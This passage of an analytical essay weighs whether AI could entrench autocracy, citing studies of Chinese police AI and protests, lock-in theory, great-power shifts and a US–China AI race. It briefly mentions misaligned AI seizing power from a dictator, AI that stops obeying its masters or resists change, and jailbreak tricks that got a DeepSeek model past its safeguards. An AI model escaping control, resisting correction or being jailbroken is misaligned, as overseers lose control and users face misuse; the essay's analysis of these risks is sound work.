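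Unrest led to more purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies signed 0.2 standard deviations more contracts for this AI in the following quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the researchers looked only at unrest predicted from the weather, a restriction that rules out many other explanations.

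The AI's effect on unrest is harder to measure. Police buy more AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues used weather again. Combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and air pressure helped predict where people would protest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI.

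Weather had a smaller effect on unrest where police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in the unrest predicted from the weather was associated with a 0.92-standard-deviation increase in actual unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, a quarter smaller. Having more of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

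The estimate is quite imprecise, since two standard errors either side of it cover everything from no effect to a cut of about half. But AI bought by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference to unrest. This suggests that the police were using the technology effectively, and that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

Two other findings bear on the discounting argument. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a state needing fewer human enforcers. Also, within two years of its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. That counts against the theory that autocracies can't become rich because political control stifles innovation.

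None of this shows that AI can keep a regime in power permanently. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI, at least so far. Their data cover one regime over seven years, during which it never came close to falling, and the events they counted were local. If AI reduced all unrest by a quarter and a regime's chance of falling dropped in proportion, a yearly risk of 5% would become 3.75%, and the regime's half-life would rise from 14 years to 18. Even a 60% reduction would raise it to only 34 years.

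Suppressing small protests could be risky for the government. *AI-tocracy* cites Peter Lorentzen's argument that local unrest helps Beijing discover what local officials are hiding. If cameras deter people from protesting, the government may not hear about a corrupt mayor until anger has spread across the province.

### AI and democracy across countries

*Why does AI hinder democratization?* (Chu, Chang and Lin, 2025) looked beyond China and found that progress in AI and communications technology over the previous ten years had held back democracy in many countries. Its explanation is that both rulers and civil society groups can use AI, but governments find it more useful because they also hold tax records, identity registers and other administrative data.

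In an invented example, a government and its opponents each get 50 points of strength from their supporters. Each side also gets points equal to the quality of the available AI multiplied by the units of data it holds, which is 10 for the government and 2 for its opponents. When the quality of AI is 1, the government leads by 60 to 52. When it is 10, the government leads by 150 to 70, although both sides have the same AI. The gap would shrink if opponents could obtain better data, for example through open-records laws or leaks.

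Chu and colleagues think the danger is greatest in autocracies and fragile democracies. This counts against the discounting argument, because a rich autocracy that had just held its first free election would be a fragile democracy. But the study combines AI with communications technology, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from AI. Ten years is also a short time. Governments may have learned to use these tools sooner than their opponents did, in which case the advantage could fade. And a finding that technology slows democratisation is very weak evidence that it could stop it forever.

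### What permanent rule would require

For that question we have to rely on theory. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote what 80,000 Hours calls the most extensive discussion it has seen of how feasible it would be to entrench a ruler's control with AI. Their report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), makes three main claims:

1. AGI would make it possible to store a detailed description of almost any set of values and preserve it without loss for a very long time.
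2. People could build institutions out of AGI systems that would faithfully pursue those values unless something outside stopped them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years.

The first claim is the most secure, because computers can correct errors in stored information by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a dictator's instructions has a 1% chance of corruption each year. A single copy would have about a 50% chance of being corrupted within 69 years. A system that compared eleven copies every year and restored the majority version would fail only if at least six were corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, or 0.04% over a million years. This assumes that the errors are independent, and a design flaw that affected all eleven copies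 would defeat the scheme.

The second claim is much less certain. Preserving an instruction exactly doesn't settle what it means in new circumstances. An AI ordered to protect the ruling party would have to decide what to do if the party split, and the two halves would disagree about the right answer. Developers also can't yet reliably make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. A dictator whose AI pursued the wrong goals might lose power to it instead of ruling through it, which would also be catastrophic.

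The third claim depends on an institution more powerful than any that has existed. Goldstein and Salib think that writers on lock-in underestimate how well liberal institutions have steered societies past predicted crises. They compare predictions of lock-in to Marx's predictions. Marx saw that early industry was concentrating wealth and expected a crisis that capitalism could not survive, but markets and elected governments adapted in ways he didn't foresee. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates the world today.

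This is a good reason to doubt that an early lead will last, but Standard Oil operated under a government that could break it up, and a dominant state would have no government above it. Goldstein and Salib also expect trade to move resources away from whoever grabs them first, but a regime that valued control more than profit could refuse to sell.

### How an institution could become dominant

The most direct route is an agreement among the great powers, as in the third claim. They might create a strong world body to prevent engineered pandemics or dangerous AI, and an autocrat might later capture it. The economist Bryan Caplan is particularly worried about this. But rivals would need to trust each other a great deal to create such a body, and they would probably insist on vetoes and inspections that made it harder to capture.

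One country could also outgrow all the others. No country has more than about a quarter of the world's output today. If a country with that share grew by 10% a year relative to the rest of the world, it would take 60 years to reach 99% of world output, and at 5% it would take 117. Rivals would have plenty of time to copy its technology or form an alliance against it. But if it doubled in size relative to the rest every year, it would need only about eight years, which may be too short for anybody to respond.

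So the danger from growth depends mostly on whether AI systems that improve AI produce a sudden, lasting gap between the leader and everyone else. Experience so far suggests that gaps are hard to keep. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, but that Chinese laboratories were not far behind, despite export controls on advanced chips. It blames their closeness on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. These methods help followers catch up, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that an early advantage need not last.

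However, a regime may not need to dominate the world to last. If AI protected it from its own people and nuclear weapons protected it from foreigners, it could survive for a very long time inside its own borders. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian group entrenching itself in one great power might be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the long-term future. The fact that no institution has ever dominated the world is less reassuring here, because the regime wouldn't need to defeat its rivals. But it would need to keep up with them through every new technology, which seems much less stable than having no rivals.

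### A short autocracy at the wrong time

An autocracy can have effects that long outlast it. Napoleon ruled France for about fifteen years, and the civil code his government introduced in 1804 still shapes the law of many countries. Stalin's government helped design the United Nations in 1945 and secured a permanent seat on its Security Council, with a veto. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Russia still has the seat.

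Advanced AI could lead to several decisions of this kind within a short time. Governments or companies may have to choose what goals the most powerful AI systems pursue, who can give them orders, and who may claim resources in space. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A regime that made these decisions could make its own blind spots permanent in the same way, even if it fell after twenty years.

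The earlier calculation put the cost of a temporary twenty-year autocracy at 1% of the value of the next thousand years. Now add a 10% chance that it makes a decision that nobody can reverse and that lowers the value of all later years by a fifth. The expected loss rises by about two percentage points, so the decision accounts for two thirds of the total. Over 100,000 years it would account for nearly all of it. (Again, the 10% and the fifth are only illustrations.)

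The timing of the important decisions therefore matters more than the regime's total lifespan. If they come within ten years, an existing autocracy that falls at a rate of 5% a year, which is fast, still has a 60% chance of lasting that long. At 2.1% a year, the average for all autocracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data, the chance is 81%. The discounting argument relies on changes that take decades, so it doesn't help if the decisions come within a few years.

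An autocrat's decisions might still be reversible. A ruler who wanted control would probably build AI systems that obeyed whoever was in charge, and a democratic successor could then give them new orders. The greater danger is a ruler who cares about a legacy and builds systems that resist change. A democratic government with a temporary majority could make the same mistake if it wanted to bind its successors forever.

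One proposed solution is to postpone the big decisions until people have had time to think about them, which some philosophers call a long reflection. Goldstein and Salib warn that such plans sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. Making everybody wait would require an institution powerful enough to stop anyone who refused, which is close to the dominant institution the plan is meant to prevent.

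### What great powers do to other countries

A brief autocracy could also change the world order if it were a leading power. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued that sudden shifts in power between the strongest states explain many of the twentieth century's waves of regime change. Democracy spread after the First World War, fascism spread after the Depression had discredited the democracies, and both democracy and communism spread after 1945. Democracy spread again when the Soviet Union collapsed.

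In Gunitsky's account, a rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. It can also reward friendly governments with trade and aid, or look so successful that other countries copy it. Rapid progress in AI could produce the kind of sudden shift in power he describes. If an autocracy gained the most from that shift, all three processes could work against democracy.

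Boix estimates that a country with ten times another's income would score 0.39 higher on a 0-to-1 democracy scale if every great power were a democracy, but no higher under the Holy Alliance. An autocracy that led the world for a few decades could therefore suspend the link between wealth and democracy, on which the discounting argument depends, in other countries as well as its own.

These waves have usually receded, however. Most of the democracies founded after the First World War had failed by 1939, fascism ended with military defeat, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell soon after Moscow stopped protecting them. The two-state model also shows a temporary shift being largely reversed. Suppose 4% of rich countries are autocracies when an autocratic power becomes dominant, and for the next thirty years 2% of democracies break down each year while 1% of autocracies fall.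 The share of autocracies rises to 41%. If the rates then return to their old levels of 0.2% for democracies and 5% for autocracies, the share drops to about 6% within fifty years.

So in this model, a period of autocratic leadership would do enormous harm without determining the long-run outcome. This conclusion holds only if the old rates return. They might not if the dominant power had spent its thirty years helping friendly rulers install AI systems that those rulers could keep using after it fell.

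### A future led by China

China is the only autocracy with a realistic chance of leading in AI soon, so the debate is mostly about China. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be transforming society. In one, the United States and its allies have tightened controls on chips and are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are nearly as good, and China has adopted them faster, sold them widely abroad and built them into its army and police.

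Anthropic argues that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules for its use, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and to monitor minorities in Xinjiang. It also thinks a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies and governments on both sides will cut corners on safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

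Anthropic's argument about repression is convincing. Its claim that whoever leads will write the world's rules is less convincing, because a lead of a year or two is very different from control. If China moved ahead, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons and allies, just as China has nuclear weapons now. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how long the Chinese Communist Party would stay in power, which heavily affects how much its rule would matter in the long run.

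The forum post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* makes the main argument on the other side, that the party might be quicker to stop a dangerous AI. Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that Chinese developers are more careful at present. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are mainly about misuse by customers, so we can't infer from them how the party would react to an AI that stopped obeying it.

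Both sides could agree that the choice depends on how each country's lead would affect the risks of permanent autocracy and uncontrolled AI. Suppose a Chinese lead carried a 20% risk of permanent autocracy and an American lead a 5% risk, and permanent autocracy would destroy half the value of the future. The expected losses from autocracy would be 10% and 2.5% of that value. A Chinese lead would be the lesser evil only if its risk of losing everything to uncontrolled AI were more than about 7.5 percentage points lower than that of an American lead. That would take a remarkable difference in caution, though a modest one would be enough if the two risks of autocracy were closer.

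An American lead in AI protects democracy only as long as the United States remains a democracy, and the risk that it won't may be growing. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, and a bigger lead would give more power to whoever controlled the American government or the country's largest AI company. 80,000 Hours's fictional story of extreme power concentration takes place in the United States, where a company called Apex AI gradually gains control of a government council.

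Major reform in China seems more likely after Xi Jinping than under him, and he may well still be in power in 2028. Even if China eventually democratises, as modernisation theory predicts, it could do so after the most important decisions about AI have been made.

This matters even to people who give present repression little weight, as the post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* does. To conclude that China's leadership would be acceptable, someone who shares its priorities would have to assume that the party would fall, or change a great deal, before it settled anything permanent.

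### What each view would have people work on

If autocracies with AI end much as earlier ones did, the discounting argument is roughly right, and people who care most about the distant future should focus on preventing human extinction and loss of control of AI. They would still have reasons to defend democracy, including the suffering people would endure under autocracy. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in only four years.

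If AI could remove most of the dangers that autocrats face, preventing autocracy matters far more than resisting it, because resistance may come too late. Preventive work would include training AI systems to obey the law instead of a particular official, and checking them for hidden loyalties. Governments could also keep people in positions where they can refuse an order. Sharing access to the best AI among several institutions would make it harder for any one to dominate the rest.

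Someone who worries mainly about a brief but decisive autocracy would pay more attention to timing. They would have reason to delay irreversible decisions and to give treaties on AI or space an expiry date, so that later governments have to renew them. The preferred policy also depends on one's view of China. Anthropic's argument supports stricter chip controls, while people who think a Chinese lead would be only slightly worse than an American one have more reason to seek an agreement with Beijing, even if the United States gives up some of its advantage.

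80,000 Hours reflects some of these distinctions in its rankings. It places extreme power concentration in its highest category, the world's most pressing problems. In its article on stable totalitarianism, it calls the problem an "emerging challenge" and recommends working on it only to some people. Stable totalitarianism would take several unlikely steps, and 80,000 Hours gives a dictator only a 5% chance of succeeding even if permanent rule is possible and the dictator tries. Extreme power concentration requires much less, because a small group in a company or an elected government could gain power gradually, without conquering anyone or having a totalitarian ideology.

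The higher ranking also doesn't depend on the group staying in power forever. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to be hard to reverse, but it counts the atrocities such a group might commit and the better futures people might miss as well. Although it knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power or start a scramble for it.
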